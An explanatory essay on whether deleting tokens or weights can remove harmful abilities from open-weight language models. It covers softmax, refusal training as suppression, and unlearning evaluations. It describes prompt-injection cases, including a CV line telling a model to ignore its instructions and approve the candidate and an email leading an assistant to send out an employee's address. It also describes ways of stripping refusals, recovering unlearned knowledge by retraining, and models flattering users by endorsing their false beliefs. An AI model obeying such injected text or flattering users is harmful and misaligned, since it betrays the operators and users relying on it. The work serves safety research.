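# Removing harmful behaviour from open-weight language models by deleting tokens or weights

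## Open weights, tokens and the argument for deletion

An open-weight language model is a text-generating AI system whose weights anyone can download, run and change. The weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to text. Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss are open-weight models. Anthropic's Claude is closed, so people can send it text over the internet but can't download its weights. In August 2026 the model-sharing platform Hugging Face hosted more than 395,000 open-weight versions of text-generating models, according to *The Tokens Remember* (2026).

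Some models can do things their developers don't want them to do, such as help someone make a biological weapon. Before publishing a model's weights, a developer would like to remove that behaviour so that no prompt or later change to the weights can bring it back. The direct way to do this seems to be to delete the words or weights that the behaviour needs. How much that achieves depends on how a model generates text, so this section explains that first.

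### One sentence on its way through a model

Developers publish a model's weights along with a tokenizer, a separate program that cuts text into tokens. Each token is a word, part of a word, a character or a byte from a fixed vocabulary. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) gives the usual size of a vocabulary as 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, most of them whole words. The Qwen3 models from the Chinese company Alibaba have 151,669, according to *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). The unfinished sentence "The lock opens with a" would probably become five tokens, "The", " lock", " opens", " with" and " a", where each space belongs to the token that follows it.

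The tokenizer then replaces each token with its number in the vocabulary, for example 976, 7514, 24215, 483 and 261 (invented here, since every tokenizer has its own numbering). Until recently, models miscounted the r's in "strawberry", which Barolo attributes to this step, because the model receives numbers for chunks of the word instead of its letters.

Each number is the index of a row in a table, E, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. The row is the token's input embedding, a list of numbers (2,880 in gpt-oss) learned during training. Tokens with similar uses end up with similar rows.

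The five rows now pass through a stack of layers, 36 of them in the larger gpt-oss model. In each layer, the attention part lets each position take in information from the positions before it, and the feed-forward part then transforms each position's list separately. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) explains that a layer adds its output to the running list rather than replacing it. The list for " a" therefore starts as the embedding of a very common word and gathers information about locks and opening as it passes through the layers. The last position's list after the last layer is the final vector, h.

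To choose the next token the model needs a second table, U, which also has one row per token. These are the output rows. The score of a token, its logit, is the inner product of h and that token's output row, in the notation of *Representational Capacity* (2026): multiply the two lists number by number and add up the results. For the whole vocabulary at once this is z = Uh. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

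pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

As a small example, suppose the vectors have three numbers instead of 2,880, the vocabulary has four tokens, and h is (2, −1, 1).

| Token | Output row | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| " key" | (2, 0, 1) | 5 | 66% |
| " code" | (1, −1, 1) | 4 | 24% |
| " click" | (1, 0, 1) | 3 | 9% |
| " spoon" | (0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0.4% |

The logit of " key" is 2×2 + (−1)×0 + 1×1 = 5. The software running the model draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process until the model produces a special token that marks the end.

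Two details of this last stage matter for deletion. First, softmax gives some probability to every token that has an output row, because the exponential of any number is positive. Even if training pushed the logit of " key" down to −20 in this context, the token would still have a chance of about three in a hundred billion. Second, whoever runs the model can change the probabilities through the software's settings. They can divide all logits by a number called the temperature before the softmax. At a temperature of 2, the chance of " key" drops to 49% and that of " spoon" rises tenfold, to 4%. They can also have the software discard all but the few most probable tokens before it draws one.

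### One table or two

E and U have the same shape, and some developers use a single table for both jobs. The model then has tied embeddings, and its logits are z = Eh (*onóna*, 2026). Others train two separate tables, which makes the embeddings untied.

Whether a model is tied depends mostly on its size. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3 models of up to 4 billion weights are tied, while Qwen3 models of 8 billion or more, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 are untied. *Ministral 3* (2026) reports that the French company Mistral tied its 3-billion-weight model to keep the vocabulary tables from dominating the total, but left the 8- and 14-billion-weight models in the same family untied. Tying saves a substantial share of the weights in small models. In Pythia 70M, a research model with 70 million weights, the two tables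 make up over 73% of the total.

Embedding and unembedding weights make up a small share of a large model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists 201,088 tokens and 1.16 billion of these weights, about 1% of the larger model's 116.8 billion. A table with 201,088 rows and 2,880 columns has 579 million weights, so the total implies two tables. Each token therefore has 5,760 weights, about one twenty-millionth of the model.

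In a tied model, changing the row for " key" alters both how the model represents the word as input and how likely it is to output it. In an untied model, a developer can change one row without the other. Lopardo and colleagues found that a token's input and output rows in OLMo-1B-0724, an untied research model, had an average cosine similarity of only 0.012, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. They also found that a tied table resembles an untied model's output table more than its input table (0.72 against 0.53, after a linear map to align the tables), so the single row in a tied model mainly serves output.

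Removing rows entirely is an ordinary engineering operation. *The Vocabulary Tax* (2026) describes a method, unrelated to safety, that makes models small enough for people's own devices by deleting every token that a chosen set of languages doesn't need.

### Fine-tuning, refusal and release

A model gets most of its knowledge in pretraining. The developer runs trillions of tokens of text through it, and at each position a training program adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. Pretraining the larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. Fine-tuning trains the same weights further on a smaller, more specific set of examples.

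Refusal training is fine-tuning for safety. *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens* (Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues, 2025) describes its effect as a shift in the output distribution, from unsafe answers to refusals when a request is harmful. The logits of tokens that open a refusal go up and those of tokens that open an answer go down, but every token keeps its rows. The paper also points to a possible weakness, which arises because the model writes one token at a time. If an attacker can make an agreeable first token likely, the rest of the answer may follow. Refusal training aims at suppression, which stops a behaviour from appearing, rather than erasure, which would also remove the ability behind it.

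A company that runs a closed model can supplement refusal training by filtering inputs and outputs, monitoring for misuse, banning accounts and withdrawing a bad version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes what changes when the weights are public. Users can switch off any filter outside the model, and they can fine-tune the model to strip its safeguards or add harmful abilities. Nobody can monitor use centrally or recall the model. The paper contrasts GPT-4o with gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o after an April 2025 update turned out to flatter users and encourage self-harm. It can't do the same for gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. When OpenAI released the gpt-oss models, it acknowledged that determined attackers could fine-tune them past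 their refusals and that it could not add protections later or revoke access.

Even so, open release has large benefits. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) mentions adaptation to under-resourced languages, use on private data that never leaves the owner's machine, and study by researchers who could not afford to train such a model. It estimates that the best open models are less than a year behind the best closed ones. A developer who wants these benefits can deal with the harms only before the upload, by changing what the file contains.

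### Who is attacking, and with what

Many people use an open-weight model without having access to its weights. For example, a company might download gpt-oss, build a recruiting tool or an email assistant on it, and offer that to its staff. Someone who wants to misuse the tool can only send it text.

One way is prompt injection, in which someone places text in a model's input so that the model follows it as an instruction, against the operator's wishes. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter's model that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application, and the model does. The attacker is a third party, as OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* stresses, and may never see the system. In 2025,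 outside researchers reported an attack on ChatGPT in which an email about staff restructuring asked the assistant to look up an employee's name and address and submit them to an outside address. The attack worked half the time in testing, according to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026).

This is hard to stop because the operator's instruction and the stranger's CV become rows from the same table and pass through the same layers. David C contrasts language models, which only predict the next token, with databases, whose software can keep commands and data apart. Developers try to train models to make this distinction, but training only changes how likely a model is to follow it. OpenAI gave gpt-oss special tokens that mark where a message begins and ends, and trained it to rank system messages above user messages and both above the output of tools. *Estimating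 Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) notes that OpenAI also trained it to refuse prompt injections.

A user can also attack by typing a jailbreak, which is a prompt written to get around the safeguards. The jailbreaker and the injector are both text-only attackers, who can change what a model reads but not its weights or the software that runs it. A weight holder has the model's files and controls the entire process of generation, so they can change the weights, the tokenizer, the temperature and any filter. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) likewise treats attacks on a model's inputs and attacks that modify its weights or internal activations as separate threat models. One person can be both kinds of attacker. Somebody may download a model to find text that works against it, then send that text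 to a company that runs an identical copy, but against the company that person is still a text-only attacker.

The distinction matters because a measure can work against one and fail against the other. Deletion is attractive because no developer can test every text an attacker might send. Che and colleagues note that there are far more strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe. With the gpt-oss vocabulary, there are about 10¹⁰⁶ such strings. A property that holds for every input by construction would make this testing unnecessary.

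### Two meanings of "safety-relevant weights"

Proposals to delete weights often use the phrase "weights that matter for safety", which can mean opposite things. One meaning is weights that support a harmful ability, which a developer would want to remove. *SafeLLM* (2025) looks for these. To find the parts of the model to suppress, it identifies the token that contributes most to a harmful output, then disables the feed-forward part of one layer at a time and measures how much the prediction of that token changes.

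Deletion can also mean removing the weights that support refusal, which is what a misuser would want. Demand for disabling safeguards is considerable, and Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to do it. Taking refusal out of a released model exposes whatever abilities it already has but adds none. *Deep Ignorance*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, distinguishes this from a stronger attack, in which the weight holder adds dangerous knowledge by training the model directly on material such as papers on biological risks.

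### The argument in five steps

Suppose the harmful content were the fact that the lock opens with a key. The case for deleting a token then runs as follows.

1. Deleting a token makes its probability zero for every input. The developer removes the output row for " key". The model computes no logit for it, and softmax has nothing to turn into a probability, whatever text came before.
2. Without the token the model cannot write the word. "Key" no longer appears in anything the model produces.
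3. Without the word the model cannot convey the content. Nobody who reads the output learns how the lock opens.
4. A model that cannot convey the content lacks the ability. The fact about the lock is missing from the model, and not just from its answers.
5. People who receive the weights cannot restore it. The ability stays missing after they have done what they like with the file.

The first three steps concern the model's output. An operator worried only about the text-only attacker could stop there, since a harmful ability that never reaches the output does not harm that operator's users. The promise a developer would like to make about an open-weight release requires all five steps. A developer who removes weights from the layers but leaves the vocabulary intact skips steps 1 to 3, but has to show directly that the ability is gone and that weight holders cannot restore it.

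## What it means for a harmful behaviour to be absent from the weights

The fourth step of the argument for deletion infers that a model lacks some content because it cannot convey it. Researchers have several tests for whether a model lacks content, and a model can pass one and fail another. As a harmless example, suppose a developer wants a model to forget that Ottawa is the capital of Canada.

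A model might refuse to name the capital of Canada. Refusal training produces this behaviour but leaves the fact in the weights.

The model might answer "Toronto" every time it is asked to name Canada's capital, but still give "Yes" a higher probability when asked whether the capital is Ottawa than when asked whether it is Toronto or Vancouver. In that case, it can still distinguish the correct answer from the wrong ones, even though it no longer produces it.

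A more thorough edit might stop the model from revealing the fact in response to the yes-or-no question or any other question anyone tries. Suppose someone then trains the model for a few minutes on the capitals of France, Japan and Kenya, which the developer had removed in the same edit, and it answers "Ottawa" when asked for the capital of Canada. The training never mentioned Canada, so the fact must have come from the weights.

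Finally, the model might behave like one whose training data didn't include the fact that Ottawa is Canada's capital. Such a model can still guess, and it will sometimes guess right, since its training data probably mentioned Ottawa as a Canadian city. But training it on other countries' capitals won't make it name Canada's reliably, because it still has to be given that fact.

| State of the model | "What is the capital of Canada?" | "Is Ottawa the capital of Canada?" | The first question again, after training on other capitals |
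|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | No answer | No answer, or yes | Ottawa |
| Recognises but doesn't produce | Toronto | Yes | Ottawa |
| Fails until retrained | Toronto | A guess | Ottawa |
| Like a model that never saw the fact | A guess | A guess | A guess |

Only the bottom row is erasure, and everything above it is suppression, however thorough. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, similarly distinguishes true forgetting from behavioural suppression and from a partial weakening of the model's internal representations. It defines true forgetting as equivalence to a model trained from scratch without the data. According to the survey, most unlearning methods that work by further training are behavioural suppression, which protects only against people who send the model ordinary prompts.

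*Deep Forgetting & Unlearning for Safely-Scoped LLMs* (Stephen Casper, writing as scasper, 2023) made an early case for removing harmful abilities from a model rather than just suppressing them. Researchers in 2023 kept finding new jailbreaks and ways to undo safety training by fine-tuning, in one case with ten examples. Casper attributed both problems to the way fine-tuning works. It rewards or penalises what a model writes, so it changes the model only superficially and abilities from pretraining survive. A developer can patch the failures that testers find, but an ability that is still in the weights can resurface in a way nobody tested. Removing the ability also protects against attacks the developer didn't foresee.

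Casper also listed criteria for successful removal. A model whose knowledge of how to make pathogens has been removed should fail a test on the subject in ordinary conversation, in rarely used languages, under jailbreaks and after fine-tuning on a small amount of data. Nobody should be able to train a classifier on its internal activations that separates workable procedures from unworkable ones. The model should still pass a school biology exam. Casper also wanted it to be unable to help when the prompt contains relevant research papers. Erasure cannot guarantee this, because a model that was never trained on the data may still be able to use the information in those papers.

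### Producing an answer and recognising it

Even unedited models recognise some answers they don't produce. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's knowledge of a fact as the share of all pairs of one right and one plausible wrong answer in which the right answer scores higher. If a model scores Ottawa above Toronto and Vancouver but below Montreal, its knowledge of Canada's capital is two thirds. The score can come from the probability that the model would write the answer, or from a simple classifier, trained on other questions, that reads the model's internal activations.

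One study asked each of three open-weight models about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a book or who married a given person, and drew 1,000 answers to each question. A classifier applied to the models' internal activations found on average 40% more knowledge than any score based on their output probabilities. The gap ranged from 14% in Llama to 57% in Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the true answer never appeared among the 1,000 samples, yet the classifier ranked it above every wrong candidate. So a tester could collect a thousand wrong answers from an unlearned model and still know little about what its weights contain.

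*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect the same gap after unlearning. It divides a model into a backbone, which computes the hidden states (the running lists of numbers inside the layers), and a decoder, which turns them into words. If the decoder is insensitive to a fact, the output can contain almost no information about it. But the information in the hidden states has a lower limit that depends only on the backbone, so changing the decoder, for example by deleting the output row for " Ottawa", cannot reduce that limit.

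To address this problem, Patil, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted from LLMs?*, count a deletion as failed if an attacker can extract from the model a short list of candidates that contains the answer. They give three reasons for not requiring the attacker to find a single answer. The attacker may be able to check each candidate, like someone trying passwords. The attacker may also be able to act on all the candidates at once, for example by harassing a person at several possible email addresses. Finally, the owner of an address would hardly accept that a model had forgotten it if it reliably appeared in a list of ten.

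Patil and colleagues then edited single facts out of models such as GPT-J, an older open-weight model, and tried to recover them. An attack succeeded if the deleted answer was among its list of up to 20 candidates. One attack took hidden states from intermediate layers and multiplied them by the output table, as if the model had stopped there. After an edit that removed "Spain" as the completion of "The Autonomous University of Madrid is in", "Spain" still ranked high in intermediate layers and dropped out only near the end. This attack recovered 38% of the deleted answers. Another attack, which needed no access to the weights, automatically rephrased the question and sampled answers. It recovered 29%. Extending the edit to remove the answer from the intermediate layers as well cut the first attack's success rate to 2.4%, but Patil and colleagues found no defence that worked against every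 attack.

The definition depends on the length of the list. There are about 200 national capitals, so a random list of 20 contains Ottawa one time in ten, and a list of all 200 always does. A developer has to fix the length in advance and compare the result with what chance would produce.

### A criterion with a budget

The tests so far differ in what they let an attacker ask or do. At the AI company Reflection, Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, put the whole range into one criterion. An edit succeeds if it meets two conditions:

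ΔU_retain(θ; θ₀) ≤ ε

max M_f(cast(a(θ))) ≤ τ, over every a in A(B) and every f in F

- θ₀ stands for the weights before the edit and θ for the weights after it.
- ΔU_retain is the loss of usefulness on everything the developer wants to keep, and ε (epsilon) is the largest loss they will accept. This U has nothing to do with the output table.
- a is an attack on the edited weights, such as fine-tuning or refusal removal, and a(θ) is the model that results. A(B) contains every attack that costs no more than the budget B.
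- cast rounds the weights to the precision in which people will run the model. Training usually works with 32-bit numbers and released files with 16-bit ones, and the rounding can wipe out a change smaller than about 0.2 to 0.4% of a weight.
- f is a query format, such as a direct question or a yes-or-no question, and F is the set of all formats that count.
- M_f is the model's score on the unwanted ability in that format, and τ (tau) is the highest score the developer will tolerate.

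The "max" makes this demanding, because the developer has to keep every combination of attack and format below τ, while an attacker needs only one above it. If the edited model names no capitals when asked directly but picks out 90% of them in yes-or-no questions, its score is 90%. The first condition rules out removing the behaviour by wrecking the whole model. In their experiments on removing the programming language Perl, Proud and Fram allowed the share of problems solved in two neighbouring languages, Python and Bash, to fall by less than 0.10 each.

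A claim that a behaviour is absent should state the attacker's budget B, in training examples, compute or both. Anyone with enough compute can train a model from scratch to do anything they like, so no edit satisfies the second condition for every B. With B at zero, the attacker can only ask the model questions, and a fairly shallow edit may pass. After some of Proud and Fram's Perl edits that stayed within their damage limits, the model regained at least half of the lost performance from eight training examples. Calling the skill absent from those models would have been right only for a budget smaller than that.

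Compute is a poor measure of how hard it is to recover a single fact. Anyone who knows the capital of Canada can teach it to a model in one sentence, but has no reason to. The attacks that matter are therefore the ones that someone who doesn't know the answer could carry out.

### Capitals the models refused to name

To test the formats, Proud and Fram trained Qwen3-8B in two separate runs to refuse certain geography questions, and to name a plausible wrong place if an attacker removed the refusal. Both versions refused all 159 held-out test questions.

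They then changed the question, without further training or altering the defended models. A much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, generated candidate answers such as Toronto, Vancouver and Ottawa. For each candidate, they asked the defended model whether it was the capital and compared the scores of "Yes" and "No" as the next token. They counted the candidate with the largest margin for "Yes" as the model's choice. When the true answer was among the candidates, the defended models picked it with a mean accuracy of 90.8%, compared with 96.2% for the original Qwen3-8B.

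However, an attacker with both models would have done slightly better by ignoring the defended one. Across all 159 facts, including those where the small model never proposed the truth, selection by the defended models was right 83.7% of the time, while the small model's own majority answer was right 85.2% of the time. Another caveat is that Proud and Fram had looked at some of these facts while planning the experiment.

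This weakens the result more as a demonstration of harm than as evidence about the weights. Each yes-or-no question named one candidate without indicating whether it was the small model's top choice, so the defended model had to separate the candidates using its own weights. But a model of the same size that was never trained on a list of capitals might also do fairly well, by choosing the city that appeared most often beside the country's name in its training data. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the 90.8% reflects knowledge and how much reflects educated guessing. The score is still close to 96.2%, which suggests that the training had removed little of what the model could recognise.

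Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which trains a model so that its internal activations on an unwanted topic move in a random direction, gave a wider gap. Proud and Fram tried 24 versions of it on geography in two Qwen3 models. In the eight runs that edited layer 27, the deepest they tried, ranking the candidates as completions of a sentence identified the correct one for only 47 to 60% of the facts. Ranking them by the probability of "Yes" identified it for every fact in all eight runs, even though all 24 versions damaged other abilities more than the limits allowed.

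Proud and Fram's experiment on film directors is harder to interpret. It used a defence that plants decoys to mislead attackers about which direction in the activations controls refusal. The attack cut refusal from at least 98.6% of test questions to at most 3.1% in all five models that had passed the initial checks. Afterwards, these models wrote the correct director for 0 to 46% of the questions, compared with 57 to 61% for models without the decoys, but they ranked the correct director first among four for 94 to 99%. This looks like the same gap, but the two measurements used different questions, and Proud and Fram had considered only attacks that kept the ranking score at 90% or more, so the high scores were partly a result of that selection. The attack also targeted refusal, not recall. The low rate of written answers could be an effect of the defence or damage from the attack.

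### Retraining on some facts to recover others

Someone who has a model's weights can retrain the model as well as rephrase a question. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) describes a relearning test in which an attacker who has some of the removed facts trains the model on them to try to recover the others.

Under a strict definition, unlearning has removed the year the World Health Organization was founded if the final weights would have been the same, apart from the randomness of training, had the true year been 1949 instead of 1948. This means the mutual information between the weights and the year is zero, so somebody who inspected the weights would learn nothing about the year. The definition only works for facts that are practically impossible to guess, so a capital city would be a poor choice.

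Nobody can compute this quantity for a real model, so the test estimates it. The researchers collect independent facts, such as the years of major twentieth-century events, and divide them at random into five groups of 157. They run the unlearning method on all five groups, retrain the model on four of them (628 facts), and test it on the fifth. Knowing when one event took place doesn't help with the date of another, so the retraining shouldn't teach the model anything about the fifth group, but it can undo a general tendency to withhold such facts. The unlearning uses plain text, while the retraining and the test use multiple-choice questions, so a method can't succeed by suppressing the facts in only one format.

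Deeb and Roger applied this mainly to Llama 3 8B and three unlearning methods: RMU, training on wrong answers, and gradient difference, which makes the unwanted text less probable and the text to be kept more probable. They measured the recovery rate, which is the unlearned model's accuracy on the fifth group after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For facts from pretraining, every method had a recovery rate of at least 88% at settings where the model lost no more than 5% of its accuracy on things it was meant to keep. Stronger settings barely lowered the recovery rate. On the historical dates, retraining still recovered the forgotten dates even when RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on the retained questions to 25%.

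The recovery rate includes lucky guesses, so it overstates how much knowledge returned. On four-option questions, a model that knows nothing scores about 25%. If the original model scored 70%, guessing alone would give a recovery rate of 36%. A recovery rate of 88% would still mean that 81% of the accuracy above chance had returned.

The exception was a dataset of invented people with random birth years. The models couldn't have met these facts in pretraining, so Deeb and Roger taught them by fine-tuning before trying to remove them. In the first version of the dataset, some names appeared twice with different dates, and unlearning seemed to fail as it had elsewhere. On the corrected data, the recovery rate stayed high for RMU but was below 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers. That is roughly the rate guessing would produce, so these two methods apparently did remove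 the facts.

Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model superficially, so its effects are easier to reverse. Their evidence comes from only one dataset, but it matters for choosing how to test unlearning. Many studies fine-tune a model on invented facts and then remove them, because invented facts are harmless and the experimenter knows exactly what the model has seen. A method that removes these facts may still fail to remove what a model learned from trillions of tokens of pretraining, which is where dangerous knowledge usually comes from.

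Other researchers still use the test. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) applies it at every stage of unlearning and compares methods at points where the models had forgotten equally well before the attack. In that comparison, the paper's own addition, MCU, lowered post-retraining accuracy on both datasets. So methods can differ in how well they resist this attack even when ordinary questions show no difference.

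### What a failed attack proves

Recovering an ability proves that it was still there, but a failed attempt is much weaker evidence that it is gone, because the attacker may have chosen the wrong learning rate, data or format. Deeb and Roger concede that their own test, which retrains a model on some of the forgotten facts to see whether the others return, might fail if an unlearning method hid each fact in a different part of the model. They checked that the test finds knowledge they knew to be present. They trained birthdays into the first half of a model's layers, froze those layers, and unlearned the birthdays by changing only the second half. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining raised it to 83%. But this check covers only one hiding place. In principle, a model could give an answer only when the prompt contains a password, and no list of attacks is long enough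 to rule that out.

The best reply is to test whether an attack recovers the ability with less effort than it would take to instil it in a model that never had it, rather than whether the attack recovers it at all. This requires a comparison model, trained in the same way on the same data minus the unwanted part. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) call it the retain model in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, and others call it an oracle. Deeb and Roger ran a check of this kind on the birthdays. A model that had never seen any of them reached at most 31.2% accuracy on the held-out group after retraining on the others, close to the 25% expected by chance.

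A comparison model also guards against the opposite mistake of treating new learning as recovery. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small model, on multiple-choice questions about some of the invented authors in a benchmark called TOFU. They chose Phi-1.5 because it is older than the benchmark and couldn't have seen it. The model's accuracy on questions about *other* invented authors rose significantly, which should have been impossible. The questions evidently shared patterns that gave away answers. A tester who saw the same rise in an unlearned model would have wrongly concluded that the knowledge was still in the weights.

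Even a prompt can supply answers that a model's weights don't contain. An earlier attack on an unlearned model had put an optimised string of 100 tokens before each question and reached nearly 55% on a test of biological knowledge. Feng and colleagues calculated that the string could hold about 1,500 bits of information and that the correct answers needed about 1,430, so in theory it could have contained them all. To see whether a string can carry knowledge in practice, they optimised one on a copy of Llama 3.2 1B that they had overtrained on the test. Putting this string before the questions raised the ordinary model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%.

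The comparison has to cover how the two models respond to training as well as how they answer. Lee, Foote and colleagues showed this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), using small models that they trained from scratch. One model learned English and Korean, and its comparison model learned only English. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the comparison model on both languages until the outputs agreed almost perfectly. Judged by its outputs, it no longer knew Korean. But when they trained both models on Korean text, the imitator learned it much faster. A third model, which started from random weights and imitated the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the comparison model. They found the same pattern when the unwanted ability was multiplication and division. So two models can give the same answers while one relearns the ability much faster because of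 the weights it started from.

The same reasoning applies to a tendency, for which there is no single fact to recover. Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, studied two reasoning models that endorsed a user's false belief when their instructions told them to please the user. One removal method cut this to 1.1% of test questions in one model and 4.9% in the other. Ten steps of fine-tuning on the removed examples brought it back to 65.2% and 82.5%. Fine-tuning the unedited models on ten such examples made them give in on only 44% and 31% of the questions where they had previously not done so. The behaviour was easier to revive than to install, which suggests that the method had suppressed it rather than removed it. The comparison is imperfect, since both unedited models already had the tendency and gave in on most other questions.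 Models that had never acquired it might have resisted more.

A developer should aim to match the output probabilities of a comparison model trained without the forgotten data. Those probabilities aren't zero. A model that had never read which city is Canada's capital would still give Ottawa some probability, so an output probability of exactly zero is a sign of intervention. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) proves more generally that an edit must depart from the comparison model's behaviour if it limits a set of answers to less probability than that model would give them. A narrow ban misses other ways of giving the answer, but a broader one suppresses answers that the retained data supports.

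For a large model, the comparison requires a second pretraining run on data with everything relevant removed, and a developer who can afford that might prefer to release the resulting model. Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) conclude in *The Geometry of Ignorance* that such a model is usually unavailable, and they use invented facts as a substitute, since no model should have learned them. They compare a model's hidden state for a question that names something with its hidden state for the same question without the name. For Harry Potter, which the models have learned about, the differences point in similar directions from question to question, while for the invented authors in TOFU the directions are scattered. This measure separated known from unknown subjects in all ten models they tried, but it was less good at predicting whether an unlearned subject would return. When the attack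 consisted of putting examples in the prompt, the correlation between scatter and recovery was about −0.5, and the sign of the correlation changed with the kind of attack.

For most released models, then, the evidence will consist of failed attacks, interpreted using smaller comparison models or invented facts. Even a perfect comparison model would only help interpret the attacks already run. The strongest claim a developer can support is that the edited model regained the ability no faster than a model that never had it, for the attacks and formats tested and up to a stated limit on attack effort.

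## What deleting a token guarantees, and against whom

Step 1 of the argument for deletion follows from the softmax formula, so a developer can prove it for every prompt. The proof doesn't rely on failed attacks, which are weak evidence that an ability is gone.

Suppose a developer removes the output row of token i from an untied model and changes nothing else. For any text, the layers compute the same final vector h as before, because they don't use the output table. Every other token j keeps its logit zⱼ. Only the sum in the denominator changes, since it no longer has a term for i:

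p′ⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / (sum of exp(zₖ) over all k ≠ i) = pⱼ / (1 − pᵢ)

The second equality holds because the remaining terms made up a share of 1 − pᵢ of the old sum. Token i has no term, so the software can't draw it. A prompt can influence the next token only through h, and the result holds for every h, so it covers any prompt, including a hidden line in a CV, a jailbreak, or an optimised string of nonsense. It also holds at every step of the output.

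Setting the token's logit to minus infinity has the same effect as deleting it, because exp(−∞) is zero, which gives the token zero probability. Sampling settings don't change this, because minus infinity divided by any temperature is still minus infinity, and discarding improbable tokens only removes more candidates.

Take three tokens, A, B and C, with logits 2, 1 and −1.

| Token | Original | A's row deleted | C's row set to zero |
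|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70.5% | none | 66.5% |
| B | 25.9% | 88.1% | 24.5% |
| C | 3.5% | 11.9% | 9.0% |

Without A, the probability of B is 25.95 / 29.46, or 88.1%. B is still about seven times as probable as C. The output changes more if the deleted token was more likely. If the token had a 1% chance in some context, the probability of each remaining token rises by about a hundredth of its old value. If it had a 99% chance, each remaining token becomes a hundred times as probable, and the model writes something it would almost never have written there, such as the same word split into smaller tokens.

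### A row of zeros is still a row

Overwriting the row with zeros instead of deleting it keeps the table's size and the token numbering unchanged, but it gives the token a logit of 0 in every context, because the inner product of a zero row with any h is 0. In the example, C's logit was −1, so zeroing its row raises its probability from 3.5% to 9.0%.

The effect can be far larger. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of −98, −99 and −101 would give A, B and C the same probabilities as 2, 1 and −1. In a model with the first set of logits, zeroing C's row would raise its logit from −101 to 0, which is 98 above A's, and the model would write almost nothing but C.

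In some models, a token with a near-zero row can become the most likely output because the other tokens' logits are strongly negative. Hewitt (2021), in *Initializing New Word Embeddings for Pretrained Language Models*, added "Aragorn", "Frodo" and "Lothlorien" to the vocabulary of GPT-2 small and gave them rows of small random numbers. The model then continued a sentence about why dogs are great with "Aragorn" five times and "Frodo" once. GPT-2 large didn't have the problem. Hewitt later reported it in Google's Gemma 2B, posting as johnhew in *Note on adding new elements to the vocabulary*. Although he was adding tokens, a near-zero row has the same effect when it results from deletion. He could only guess that the strongly negative logits were an accident of training, so a developer would have to check each model.

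Other fixed rows don't give a guarantee either. A row that produces a logit of −20 for some h produces +20 for −h, so its safety depends on which vectors the layers can compute. Hewitt's remedy for added tokens was to use the average of the existing rows, which provably keeps the token's probability at or below 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of other tokens. With gpt-oss's vocabulary, that limit is about one in 200,000, which is low but not zero.

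A few models, such as GPT-J and Phi-2, add a constant called a bias to each token's logit (Land and Bartolo, 2024, *Fishing for Magikarp*). In those models, a developer could keep a token's row and set the token's bias to minus infinity. Most open models have no such constant, so a developer can only delete the token or ban it in the software.

### Bans in the software

An operator can ban a token without changing the weights. vLLM, a widely used program for running open models, accepts a list of allowed tokens or banned words with each request. It sets the logit of a banned token to minus infinity. If a banned word takes several tokens, vLLM blocks only the last one, and only when it would complete the word. vLLM also routinely discards the logits of padding rows, which don't correspond to any token, before sampling.

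Another setting, logit bias, adds a number between −100 and 100 to a token's logit. A bias of −100 multiplies the token's odds by about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. That should keep the token from being chosen in almost any context, but a token whose logit was more than 100 above the others would still be the most likely. On its help page, OpenAI promises only that this setting strongly discourages a token.

In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) tested a token ban on the Italian version of Taboo, a game in which players describe a word without using certain others. They set the score of every token that could begin a forbidden word or one of its relatives to minus infinity. Gemma 3 4B then followed the rules on 98.5% of 194 cards, compared with 34.0% when it had neither the ban nor instructions about which words to avoid. Nearly all the remaining failures were descriptions that gave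 away the target word, which the ban didn't cover. A software ban also covers only the part of the output where the operator applies it. With gpt-oss-20b, they applied it to the final description but not to the model's reasoning text.

### Input row, output row or both

The variants differ in what they do against text-only attackers and weight holders.

| What is missing | Can the model write the token? | Text-only attacker | Weight holder |
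|---|---|---|---|
| Input row only | Yes | Can still make the model write it | Has the output row already |
| Output row only | No | Can't make the model write it | Has to add an output row |
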